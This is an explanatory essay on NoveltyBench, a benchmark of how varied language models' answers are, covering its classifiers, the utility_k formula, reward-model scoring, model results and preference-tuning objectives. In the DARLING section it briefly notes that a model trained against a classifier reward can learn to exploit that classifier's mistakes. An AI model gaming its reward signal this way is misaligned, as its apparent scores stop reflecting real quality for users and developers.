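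Stories are a harder test because they are long. According to Li and colleagues, the original classifier could read at most 512 tokens. Two 500-word stories come to well over 1,000 tokens, so the classifier would have to judge them from only part of the text. *GENIE* provides the most direct evidence on answers of that length. It had another model rewrite each of 100 model-written stories, changing a single feature, such as the plot or the setting, and keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. It also included three paraphrases of each story, which changed the wording but kept the content.

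They then used NoveltyBench's classifier to score each version's novelty relative to a pool of 3,404 other stories, and measured how much the score changed. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Change to the story | NoveltyBench classifier | GENIE's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Characters | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Setting | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Plot | 0.30 | 0.71 |
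| Social atmosphere | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Perspective | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| Style | 0.07 | 0.38 |

A measure of functional equivalence should stay the same when a story is paraphrased and change a lot when its plot changes. The classifier's output instead changed more than twice as much for a paraphrase as for a new plot. It changed little with style, which is arguably correct because Zhang and colleagues set out to ignore small differences of style, but this makes its response to paraphrases even odder. The researchers attribute this to the classifier being optimised for short answers.

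Their experiment did not ask the classifier to compare an original story directly with its paraphrase. That comparison is closer to what NoveltyBench does when a model retells a plot, so the effect on distinct_k could be smaller. Some changes were also forced, such as retelling a story in the collective voice of canned goods. Even so, distinct_10 may partly reward rewording on story prompts, and NoveltyBench has quite a few of them.

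### Later classifiers and judges

DARLING is a training method that rewards a model for answers that are both good and different. Li and colleagues needed a classifier for it that could handle longer text, so they fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a newer model that can read 8,192 tokens at once, on NoveltyBench's 1,000 training pairs. It got 78 of the same 100 held-out pairs right, one fewer than the original classifier. GPT-4o and o1-mini, given written instructions but no fine-tuning, did worse than both.

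The larger window therefore did not raise accuracy, although a test with few long answers would hardly show an improvement. The new classifier's input also contains only the two answers, without the prompt, so it lacks the context to determine whether a change of name matters.

GPT-4o's poor result here seems to conflict with its good one in Jain and colleagues' test. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same general question for every prompt, whether the second answer would add substantially new or different information. A new reason for buying the same car could count. The tests also used different labels, and a classifier trained on NoveltyBench's labels has an advantage on labels from the same source that it loses when other people do the labelling.

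For training, DARLING needs a score for each answer, and distinct_k gives only one for the whole sample. Li and colleagues therefore use the share of the other answers that the classifier judges different:

diversity of answer i = number of other answers judged different from i / (n − 1)

In their example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so it scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes get the full score of 1. A model trained with a classifier as its reward can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A test on NoveltyBench might not reveal this, since the reward and test classifiers were trained on the same labels.

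DARLING has a second classifier, which predicts whether two solutions to a mathematics problem use different strategies. Li and colleagues built it on the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and it scored 89% on 200 held-out examples. This score is not comparable with NoveltyBench's 79%, because the labels for the mathematics pairs came from another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 89% is therefore the rate at which the classifier reproduces that model's labels, and it does not directly measure how often either model's labels would match a mathematician's.

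*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how far a chat assistant's stored memories of a user narrow its answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the question and all ten answers at once and sorts the answers into groups, with each answer in exactly one group. This replaces pairwise comparison, so there are no random draws and no inconsistent pairwise verdicts to affect the count. The order of the answers in the prompt could still influence the grouping, as language models are often sensitive to order.

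The judge also sees the question. Its instructions are to group answers that give the same thing in reply, even if their explanations differ, a case that NoveltyBench's definition doesn't settle. When the question asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event, the judge put "Pat Metheny" for France and "Pat Metheny" for the United States in one class. Li and colleagues, however, describe two answers from their trained model as meaningfully distinct, though both recommend the shop Bellroy for a leather wallet and only the reasons differ. Distinct_10 scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same answers.

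To check the judge, Tan and colleagues had two people independently group 100 sets of ten answers. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of answers belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The judge scored 0.762 against one person and 0.791 against the other, close to the 0.843 between the two people. This test is more relevant than accuracy on pairs because it checks the groups themselves. Each answer in MemBubble is a single item, such as a musician or a type of puzzle, so the result may not carry over to stories.

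Tan and colleagues also report class entropy, which, like the Vendi score, depends on how common each answer is. If p_j is the share of answers in class j, then

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

When asked for the musician without access to any memories, GPT-5.6-Luna named Yo-Yo Ma seven times and Fela Kuti, A.R. Rahman and Burna Boy once each. This gives a distinct_10 of 4 and an entropy of 1.36 bits. When the model could read the user's whole conversation history, it named Yo-Yo Ma six times, Angélique Kidjo twice, and Youssou N'Dour and Herbie Hancock once each. The distinct_10 was again 4, but the entropy rose to 1.57 bits.

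## Scoring novelty and quality together for a user with limited patience

A model can get a high distinct_k by giving many different bad answers. Ten unusable names for a filly count as much as ten good ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report utility_k, which rates the quality of each new answer from 1 to 10 and gives later answers less weight, since fewer users would keep asking long enough to see them. They took the weights from research on search engines.

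### Rank-biased precision

Researchers want a single score for the ranked list a search engine returns, in which some results are useful and others are not. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, proposed scoring the list by how useful it would be to a user reading from the top. Older measures often relied on recall, the share of all useful documents that the search found. Moffat and Zobel objected that users cannot judge recall, because they never see the useful documents the search missed.

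Their imaginary user always reads the first result. After each result, the user goes on to the next with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p. To reach result i, the user has to continue i − 1 times, which happens with probability p^(i−1). The average number of results read is 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), which is five when p is 0.8. If r_i is the value of result i (1 for useful, 0 for useless), the user can expect a total of Σ p^(i−1) · r_i. Dividing by the average number of results read gives rank-biased precision:

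RBP = (1 − p) · Σ p^(i−1) · r_i

The score is therefore a rate. Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, describe it as the gain per document inspected.

### From search results to repeated answers

Zhang and colleagues replace the ranked list with k independent answers to one prompt. Their user reads the first answer, asks for another with probability p, which they call patience, and otherwise leaves. An answer that falls into the same equivalence class as an earlier one is worth nothing. The formula is

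utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i, summed over i = 1 to k

Here u_i is the quality mark of the i-th answer, and new_i is 1 if that answer opens a new class and 0 if it repeats an old one. The factor p^(i−1) is again the probability that the user reaches the i-th answer.

The fraction in front differs from the 1 − p of rank-biased precision because the sample ends after k answers. A user who can see at most k answers reads (1 − p^k)/(1 − p) of them on average, which is 4.46 for k = 10 and p = 0.8. The fraction is one divided by that number. It makes the weights add up to one, so ten different answers of quality 10 score 10. With 1 − p instead, about 11% of the weight would fall on answers after the tenth, which were never sampled. Because of the division, the score is the average value per answer read, although the NoveltyBench website describes it as the cumulative value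 a user gets.

With k = 10 and p = 0.8, the ten weights are 0.224, 0.179, 0.143, 0.115, 0.092, 0.073, 0.059, 0.047, 0.038 and 0.030. Suppose every answer has quality 8. A model that gives the same answer ten times gets only the first weight and scores 0.224 · 8 = 1.79. A model whose answers fall into three classes scores 4.37 if the classes first appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, but only 3.09 if they first appear at positions 1, 4 and 8, although distinct_10 is 3 in both cases.

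That difference may be luck on a single prompt, but over many prompts it reflects the response distribution. A model that samples evenly from three answers of quality 8 averages 3.83, while one that gives the first answer 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time averages 2.45. So utility_k, unlike a count of classes, is higher when a model produces its alternatives early.

It also rewards variety heavily. Ten distinct answers of quality 4 score 4.0, more than twice as much as one answer of quality 8 given ten times. Because a new answer gets at least 1 and a repeat gets 0, even ten different answers of the lowest quality score 1.0, more than the 0.90 for one answer of quality 4 given ten times.

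As with distinct_k, the prompt can limit the score. A model that simulated a fair coin perfectly, with every answer marked 10, would average about 3.7. Zhang, Park and Moffat (2009), in *Click-based evidence for decaying weight distributions in search effectiveness metrics*, point out a similar difficulty in search, where the highest possible rank-biased precision for a query is unknown unless someone knows how many useful documents exist. Values of utility_k for different k are also not comparable. The model that repeats one answer of quality 8 would score 1.92 with k = 8.

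### How patience changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8 without giving a reason, but search researchers have also used this value. *Adaptive Persistence for Search Effectiveness Measures* (Jiang and Allan, 2017) reports that Moffat and Zobel used 0.95 and 0.8 for patient users and 0.5 for impatient ones. The table applies these values, and p = 0, to the examples above.

| Ten answers | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
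|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, quality 8 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Three classes, appearing 1st, 2nd and 3rd, quality 8 | 8.00 | 7.01 | 4.37 | 2.84 |
| Three classes, appearing 1st, 4th and 8th, quality 8 | 8.00 | 4.54 | 3.09 | 2.55 |
| Ten classes, quality 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The varied but mediocre model ranks last at a patience of p = 0 and first at p = 0.95. It ties with the fully repetitive model at almost exactly p = 0.5 and passes the better of the two three-class samples at about p = 0.84, just above the benchmark's setting. A modest change in p could therefore reverse the order of two models.

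At p = 0 the user reads one answer and leaves, so only the quality of the first answer counts. Zhang and colleagues say their score then reduces to an ordinary evaluation. Of the 67 benchmark papers they reviewed from two conferences in 2024 and 2025, more than 90% judged models on a single answer or the best of several. As p approaches 1, the weights on all ten positions become nearly equal, which would suit a developer who generates ten candidates at once and reads them all.

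The scores in the first three rows fall because a more patient user reads more of the repetitive model's answers, and the extra ones add nothing. At a patience of 0.8, the user reads 4.46 answers on average instead of one, so the score drops from 8 to 1.79, although the one good answer is worth as much as before. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of open-weight models against patience and describe the decline as models becoming less useful to users who demand more variety. A more exact description would be a decline in value per answer. Comparisons between models at the same p are unaffected, because the formula divides every model's total by the same number.

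### One level of patience for everyone

There is some evidence for a p of 0.8 in web search. Park and Zhang (2007), in *On the distribution of user persistence for rank-biased precision*, developed a way to fit p to users' behaviour and applied it to a query log from Microsoft's search engine. Zhang, Park and Moffat cite that work and call 0.8 realistic. They also compared weighting schemes with a Microsoft click log. Among schemes that use the same weights for every list, the best fit came from weights that shrink by a constant factor, as in rank-biased precision.

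Jiang and Allan's results suggest that p depends on the task. They tested how well different values of p predicted clicks in two datasets. In a laboratory study with 80 search sessions on fairly complex tasks, 0.8 did much better than 0.5, but 0.5 did better on over a million result pages from the Russian search engine Yandex. Eye-tracking in the laboratory study also showed that people were less likely to look far down a page of poor results, which no constant p can reproduce.

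Holding p constant may be a smaller problem than the value chosen, however. When Jiang and Allan fitted one value of p to the eye-tracking data, the prediction error fell from 252.7 (with p at 0.8) to 224.3. Letting p vary with the contents of the page reduced it only slightly more, to 222.4. A benchmark could therefore use a single value if someone measured it for the users in question. Zhang and colleagues did not measure it for users of chat models. Asking for another answer and waiting for it probably takes more effort than glancing at the next search result, so a realistic value might be lower.

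*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) relates p to what a person wants: someone who hopes to find as many useful items as possible should have a higher p. Moffat and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. In their measure, called INST, the probability of continuing after item i is

C(i) = ((i + T + T_i − 1)/(i + T + T_i))²

T is the number of useful items the user expects to need, and T_i is the number still missing after item i. If the first suggestion is good, a rider who needs one name for a horse (T = 1) has a 25% chance of asking for another, while a novelist who needs ten horse names (T = 10) has a 90% chance. In NoveltyBench, the chance is 80% for both.

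A constant p also means that someone who has received the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid four times is as likely to ask again as someone who has received four different cars. It isn't obvious which of them should be more persistent. In INST, people who have found less of what they need are more likely to continue, but Jiang and Allan's eye-tracking data show people giving up on poor results, so a user who wants an alternative to the Toyota might keep asking or give up. Zhang and colleagues call for user studies of how people interact with chat models and how their wish for variety differs between kinds of prompt.

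### What repeats and new answers are worth

Giving a repeat a value of zero follows from the definition of functional equivalence, but the formula treats "little benefit" as "none", so one doubtful verdict can change the score considerably. For example, if the first three of GPT-4o's five names for the filly count as one class and each name has a quality of 8, utility_5 is 4.57 if Luna Mist counts as new and 3.60 if the classifier matches it with an earlier name.

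The rule also counts only the first answer in each class. If a model tells a joke badly and then tells the same joke well, the second version scores nothing. The total score is higher if the good version comes first, although a user who reads both sees the same two versions either way.

I think the larger difficulty is that the formula adds up the value of new answers, so a tenth car recommendation is worth as much as the first to anyone who gets that far. That fits a novelist collecting names. But someone buying one car needs one recommendation that suits them, and ten mediocre suggestions may be no better than a single good one.

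A different user model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an answer of quality 8 suits a user with probability 0.8 and one of quality 4 with probability 0.4, that different answers succeed or fail independently, and that the user stops as soon as one suits. After a failure, the user asks again with probability 0.8. The repetitive model satisfies 80% of users with its first answer and nobody afterwards. The varied model satisfies

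0.4 / (1 − 0.8 · 0.6) = 0.77

or 77% of them, and the limit of ten answers hardly changes this. So the two models come out nearly level, whereas utility_10 puts the varied one ahead by 4.0 to 1.79. The numbers are invented, but the idea that people tend to stop once they have found something useful is common in search research. Jiang and Allan describe a whole group of measures, known as cascade models, that rest on it. Variety still has value for such a user, because it gives a second chance when the first answer fails. It just has less value than NoveltyBench assigns to it.

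Another possibility is to combine novelty and quality so that neither can make up for the lack of the other. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* uses the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data and a quality score for the task:

H = 2 · originality · quality / (originality + quality)

When originality and quality are both 0.5, their harmonic mean, H, is 0.5. When originality is 0.9 and quality is 0.1, H is only 0.18, although the ordinary average is still 0.5. Originality here means distance from the training data, so a model that gave the same original answer every time could still score well. H therefore can't replace utility_k, but using a harmonic mean to combine novelty and quality would stop worthless variety from beating a decent repeated answer.

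### A user who asks for something else

Independent sampling matches a user who presses "regenerate" or opens a new conversation each time. A dissatisfied user would more likely write "give me another one" in the same conversation. Because the first answer would still be in the model's context, the model would be less likely to suggest Silvermist again.

Search researchers found the same gap between the user model and real behaviour. In *From a User Model for Query Sessions to Session Rank Biased Precision*, Lipani, Carterette and Yilmaz note that people constantly choose between reading further down the list and rewriting the query, so they extend rank-biased precision to cover a whole session of rewritten queries. A comparable score for chat models would include follow-up requests and reworded prompts.

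NoveltyBench addresses this. It tested follow-up requests separately and found that they bring out much more variety, but it considers such workarounds cumbersome and argues that a broader response distribution would help however people phrase their prompts. That is a good reason to measure independent samples, but it doesn't show that users experience them. Utility_k probably underestimates what a person in a conversation gets from models that respond well to "another one".

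The patience model also doesn't capture repetition across users who each ask a question once. If they all receive the same car recommendation, none of them sees a repeat, and a patience of 0 describes each of them correctly. Distinct_k fits that case better, since it can be read as the number of different answers k people would receive.

### Where the quality marks come from

Zhang and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an open reward model, for u_i. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward* how they built the series from only 80,000 carefully filtered preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose this model because it was among the best on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two responses, and because it beat larger models such as a 70-billion-parameter one from Nvidia.

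A reward model's raw output has no natural scale, so the team had to convert it into marks from 1 to 10. They ran the reward model on 2,400 answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and set the conversion so that the distribution of converted scores matched that of the marks GPT-4 had given. If GPT-4 gave a fifth of the answers a 10, for example, the highest fifth of the reward scores would become 10s.

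Even when the distributions match, the reward model could give as many 10s as GPT-4 and still rank the answers quite differently. The cut-offs also come from material rather different from NoveltyBench's open-ended requests, since MT-Bench includes mathematics and programming.

Using the same cut-offs for every prompt creates a further problem. Training usually compares responses to the same prompt, so only the difference between two scores matters. Adding three points to the score of every answer about fillies would not change any comparison. The training therefore doesn't guarantee that a given score means the same quality for a filly's name as for a short story, but the conversion treats it as if it does. Averages over many prompts may hide the effect when two models answer the same set, but scores for different kinds of prompt are harder to compare.

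The choice of reward model also affects the scores. In the UK government's version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a different reward model changed GPT-4o mini's utility_10 much more than its distinct_10. Developers can also train on the reward model used for scoring. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) used the same Skywork model as a quality signal to train some of the models they then tested on NoveltyBench. Higher scores for those models could partly reflect a better fit to the Skywork model's scoring.

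Ismayilzada and colleagues also call the benchmark's second score "quality", and remark that small models often beat larger ones on it. Zhang and colleagues do report higher scores for those small models, but they call the score utility, and it includes variety. When only one answer counts, the larger models do better.

### Low marks for unusual answers

If annotators favour familiar text (typicality bias), a reward model trained on their judgements will probably favour it too, and give lower scores to the unusual answers that distinguish a varied model from a repetitive one. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* raises a similar concern that non-expert judges may prefer text a model has memorised.

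*GENIE* provides some indirect evidence from another automatic judge, LitBench, which scores the quality of creative writing. LitBench gave model-written stories lower scores after every kind of change, even paraphrase. The rewriting may have made the stories worse, or LitBench may give higher scores to a model's default wording, in which case it would penalise departures from that wording even when they improve the story.

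Suppose ten different names all deserve an 8, but such a bias leads the reward model to give an 8 only to the first two, which are stock names, and a 5 to the eight unusual ones. The utility_k score then falls from 8.0 to 6.2. That is still far above the 1.79 of a model that repeats one stock name, so a bias of this size would not hide severe mode collapse. But it could easily change which of two models with similar variety ranks higher, and it would count against a method that made answers more unusual.

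In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a random string before each answer and use the string to choose what to say. They sampled eight answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts. The method raised the average number of distinct answers from 5.57 to 6.19 compared with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, but utility fell slightly, from 6.03 to 5.92.

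The difference was largest for requests for names. Both methods produced 7.57 distinct names out of eight, but utility was 7.75 with ordinary sampling and 6.62 with random strings. With so few repeats, the order in which new names appeared can explain at most about half of that gap, so the reward model must have scored the names from random strings lower. Those names may have been worse or just less familiar, and human ratings would be needed to tell which.

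## What NoveltyBench found

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues published results for 20 chat models. The nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini line each averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts at a prompt. Among these nine, GPT-4o had the highest average, 2.88, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

### The prompts and the human answers

The team compiled 100 of the 1,100 prompts by hand, in four categories. Randomness prompts ask for a random choice, such as the roll of the twenty-sided die. Factual prompts have many correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"). Creative prompts ask for a riddle, a poem or a story. Subjective prompts ask for an opinion, such as the best car to get in 2023.

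The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Most WildChat requests don't allow several valid answers, so the team filtered them. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, first removed inappropriate prompts. The team then removed duplicates by internet address, because a few heavy users had skewed the collection towards topics such as anime. Finally, GPT-4o selected English prompts that contained one clear request, called for ordinary language rather than code or images, and allowed different answers. This filter would accept a request for a salmon recipe but not a request to rewrite a given text.

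To check this last step, the team labelled 100 prompts by hand, half of which GPT-4o had accepted, and agreed with GPT-4o on 85. If all 15 disagreements were over accepted prompts, 30% of the accepted prompts in the sample would not belong in the benchmark. The paper's appendix lists ten randomly chosen prompts, including "How can I learn to code?" and a request to introduce "audit" as a research method in social science. A user might not want ten different answers to either. WildChat prompts make up about 91% of the benchmark, so the overall scores mostly reflect requests like these rather than ones about dice or horse names.

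The eight people who suggested names for the filly were authors of the paper, and each of them answered all 100 curated prompts. Asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, they came up with seven different people. GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times in five attempts and Terence Tao once. Zhang and colleagues regard their group as a lower limit on human variety, since all eight worked or studied at the same institution. There may also be a bias in the other direction. The writers presumably knew that the benchmark was about variety, which could have encouraged unusual answers. (One of them chose a 2025 Rivian as the best car to get in 2023.)

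NoveltyBench has no human answers to the WildChat prompts and shows human scores only as lines on a chart of eight-answer samples, so there is no human figure to compare directly with GPT-4o's 2.88.

### Scores of the 20 models

The table gives the averages from the revised paper, with the highest utility first. Both scores have a maximum of 10.

| Model | utility_10 | distinct_10 |
|---|---|---|
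| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Command R7B | 3.35 | 3.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 3.20 | 2.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.17 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.11 | 2.65 |
| Command R+ | 3.08 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.98 | 2.68 |
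| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.73 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.67 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.64 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.36 | 1.76 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the Llama family, produced the most distinct answers but ranked fifteenth on utility. Gemma 2 2B produced about one fewer distinct answer and ranked first on utility. The formula for utility_10 gives an estimate of the average quality of their answers. When samples are independent, each further draw is less likely to produce a new class of answer, which limits the share of the total weight that new answers can receive. For Llama 3.2 1B that share is between 72% and 87%, so its utility of 2.81 implies an average quality of roughly 3.2 to 3.9 out of 10. The same calculation gives 5.8 to 7.4 for Gemma 2 2B and 6.6 to 8.1 for Claude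 3.5 Sonnet.

Much of Llama 3.2 1B's variety therefore consists of poor answers, and a benchmark that only counted classes would have ranked it first. Gemma 2 2B shows that a small model can give varied answers of decent quality. It doesn't owe this to much greater knowledge, since both models scored close to guessing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 16% for Gemma 2 2B and 12% for Llama 3.2 1B.

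Gemma's lead on utility may come partly from the choice of reward model. The three Gemma 2 models take the first three places, and the reward model that scored all the answers is built on Gemma 2 27B, so it may score answers in the Gemma style higher. Scoring the same answers with an unrelated reward model would test this.

### The correction

The first version of the paper gave higher distinct scores, including 2.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.88 for GPT-4o and 7.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. All 20 scores were exactly 1.00 above the revised figures. The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website still listed the old scores in August 2025. The revised paper doesn't explain the change, but a constant difference suggests a counting error, such as starting the count of classes one too high. On the old scale, a model that repeated a single answer ten times would have scored 2 instead of 1.

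The correction does not change the ranking or the utility scores, but it changes the ratios between models' distinct scores. Gemma 2 2B had 2.4 times as many distinct answers as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old figures and has 3.2 times as many on the new ones. The correction also affects what percentage gains in later work mean. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), which proposes a method called PRISM for making models' answers more varied, reports a 28% higher distinct score for GPT-4o mini. That would be about 1.0 extra class on the old baseline of 3.65 but about 0.7 on the corrected baseline of 2.65.

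An independent run supports the corrected figures. GPT-4o mini scored 2.62 on the UK government's version of NoveltyBench, close to the revised 2.65 and far from the original 3.65. It scored slightly higher on the curated prompts (2.86) than on the WildChat prompts (2.59).

Utility moved further, from 3.11 to 3.55, because the run's reward model had 1.7 billion parameters instead of 27 billion. In the table above, a score of 3.55 would move GPT-4o mini from eleventh place to fifth, well ahead of GPT-4o. Utility scores from different reward models therefore don't belong in one ranking.

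### Larger models and variety

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models often vary less than smaller ones in the same family. In Gemma 2, both scores fall with each increase in size. The pattern is less regular in other families. The table allows 12 comparisons between a model and the next larger one of its generation, if Llama counts as one family and the closed models, whose sizes are secret, are ordered by product tier. The distinct score falls in eight of these comparisons and rises in four: from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, from Command R to Command R+, and in the Llama family from 3B to 8B and from 70B to 405B. One of the eight falls, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to Flash, is only 0.02.

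Utility follows model size even less closely. Among the Llama models, it rises from 2.81 at 1B to 3.76 at 8B, because the smallest models' poor answers lower their utility more than their variety raises it.

The Llama figures also mix three releases, which Meta tuned at different times. Schapiro and colleagues list a NoveltyBench utility of 3.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a model missing from the original table. Within the 3.1 release, utility falls with size, from 3.76 at 8B to 3.72 at 70B and 3.39 at 405B. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model, scores only 2.87. This drop between the two 70B models is more than twice the drop from 8B to 405B within the 3.1 release.

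Newer models in other families also tend to have lower utility scores than their predecessors. Gemma 3 27B scores 2.26, compared with 3.77 for Gemma 2 27B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 2.50, compared with 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek's V3-0324 is a small exception, at 3.20 against 3.12 for the company's earlier chat model. Some of the added scores may come from separate runs, so small differences mean little, and a lower utility score can reflect a loss of either variety or quality. But newer models seldom give worse single answers than their predecessors, so a loss of variety is the likelier explanation for the large drops. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

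Comparisons across model families also suggest that more capable models give less varied answers, though the link is loose. Schapiro and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench utility and MMLU-Pro scores, which could be chance with only about 30 models. The correlation was −0.59 between MMLU-Pro scores and the average embedding distance between a model's answers in the "artificial hivemind" data, a measure that ignores quality. Better models may make up for some of the utility they lose through repetition by giving higher-quality answers.

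### Other ways of asking

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different prompting could bring out more variety. They took eight answers to each curated prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and compared plain resampling with three alternatives:

- a different paraphrase of the prompt for each answer
- a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to give each user a novel answer
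- in-context regeneration, in which the model sees all its earlier answers and has to give a different one

Paraphrases and the system prompt's general request for originality increased variety only a little. With in-context regeneration, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers, which shows that they could give other answers. A model can't deliberately avoid previous answers that aren't in its context, and it may give the same "novel" answer every time.

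GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the human writers on utility under in-context regeneration. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added diversity, but if the models only matched the humans on variety, their advantage probably came from higher quality scores. The human answers were often a single word, such as "Greg" or "17", whereas GPT-4o explained why Silver Mist suits a dappled-grey filly. A reward model trained on chat responses may well prefer the longer reply, even when the user only wanted a name.

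Paraphrasing did better in a later experiment by Misaki and Akiba with DeepSeek-R1. At a temperature of 0.6, it raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.70 to 5.63 and utility from 5.17 to 5.57. The number of distinct answers rose most for product recommendations, from 4.14 to 5.86, while random choices became slightly less varied. The lower temperature probably left more room for improvement than Zhang and colleagues' setting of 1. Raising the temperature to 1 instead gave almost as many distinct answers as paraphrasing and a higher utility.

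In-context regeneration takes more time and compute, since the model must generate its answers one after another and process all the previous ones each time. It also doesn't make answers more varied across users who each ask once.

### Newer models

All 20 models in the original table are now old. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) reports NoveltyBench scores for four models from late 2025 and 2026, again with ten answers per prompt. Schapiro and colleagues give scores on the utility metric, but not the distinct metric, for several models from 2025.

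| Model | distinct_10 | utility_10 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.71 | 3.43 | Abaskohi and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.23 | 3.31 | Abaskohi and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.19 | Abaskohi and colleagues |
| Mercury 2 | 2.47 | 2.89 | Abaskohi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | – | 3.89 | Schapiro and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.24 | Schapiro and colleagues |
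| Llama 4 Scout | – | 3.14 | Schapiro and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 2.26 | Schapiro and colleagues |

The newer models have made little progress. Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, gives 0.83 more distinct answers than GPT-4o, but its utility is only 0.16 higher. Mercury 2 scores below GPT-4o on both measures, although it generates text by diffusion, which refines many tokens at once instead of adding one at a time. Abaskohi and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 1B match those in the revised NoveltyBench paper, so they used the corrected scale. The utility comparison is valid only if they also used the original reward model and the full set of prompts.

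DeepSeek-R1 looks much more varied in Misaki and Akiba's tests, where the baseline gave 4.70 distinct answers on the curated prompts and 3.39 on the WildChat prompts. But they took eight answers instead of ten, so these scores aren't directly comparable with NoveltyBench's, and they asked the model to be diverse even in the baseline. GPT-4o mini also gave fewer distinct answers on the WildChat prompts, though the gap was smaller. A study that uses only the curated prompts will therefore tend to make a model look more varied than the full benchmark would.

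Neither table includes a NoveltyBench score for GPT-5 or its successors, or for the Claude 4 series. Both papers report other tests of some of these models, and the results suggest that the problem persists. Abaskohi and colleagues' own benchmark has 448 problems about the outcome of a known random process, such as a draw from a Poisson distribution or the output of a short program. They asked each model for 100 independent answers to each problem, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning turned off, and used a statistical test to compare the answers with 10,000 true draws. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, and Nemotron 3 Super, the best model, on 33%.

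To pass this test, a model must give varied answers with the right frequencies. Across seven models, the pass rate correlated positively with NoveltyBench utility (0.65) and slightly negatively with the distinct score (−0.21). Abaskohi and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a sign that raw diversity is not enough. But that correlation is negative only because of Llama 3.2 1B, which has by far the most distinct answers and the lowest pass rate. Without it, the correlation is about +0.58.

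Schapiro and colleagues gave models a test from psychology that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of 55 models, yet at a temperature of 1 it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Its lists contained 98 different words out of a possible 400, while Command R+ from August 2024 used 351. The words within each GPT-5.4 list varied widely, but the lists were much alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists, and it still did so at a temperature of 2.

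## How the preference-tuning objective concentrates answers

Some of this repetition may follow from the preference-tuning objective itself. A short calculation gives the optimal response distribution for training with a KL penalty, and that distribution is often narrow even when many good answers exist.

For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the reward. Training aims to maximise

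J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and multiplying it by β gives the KL penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

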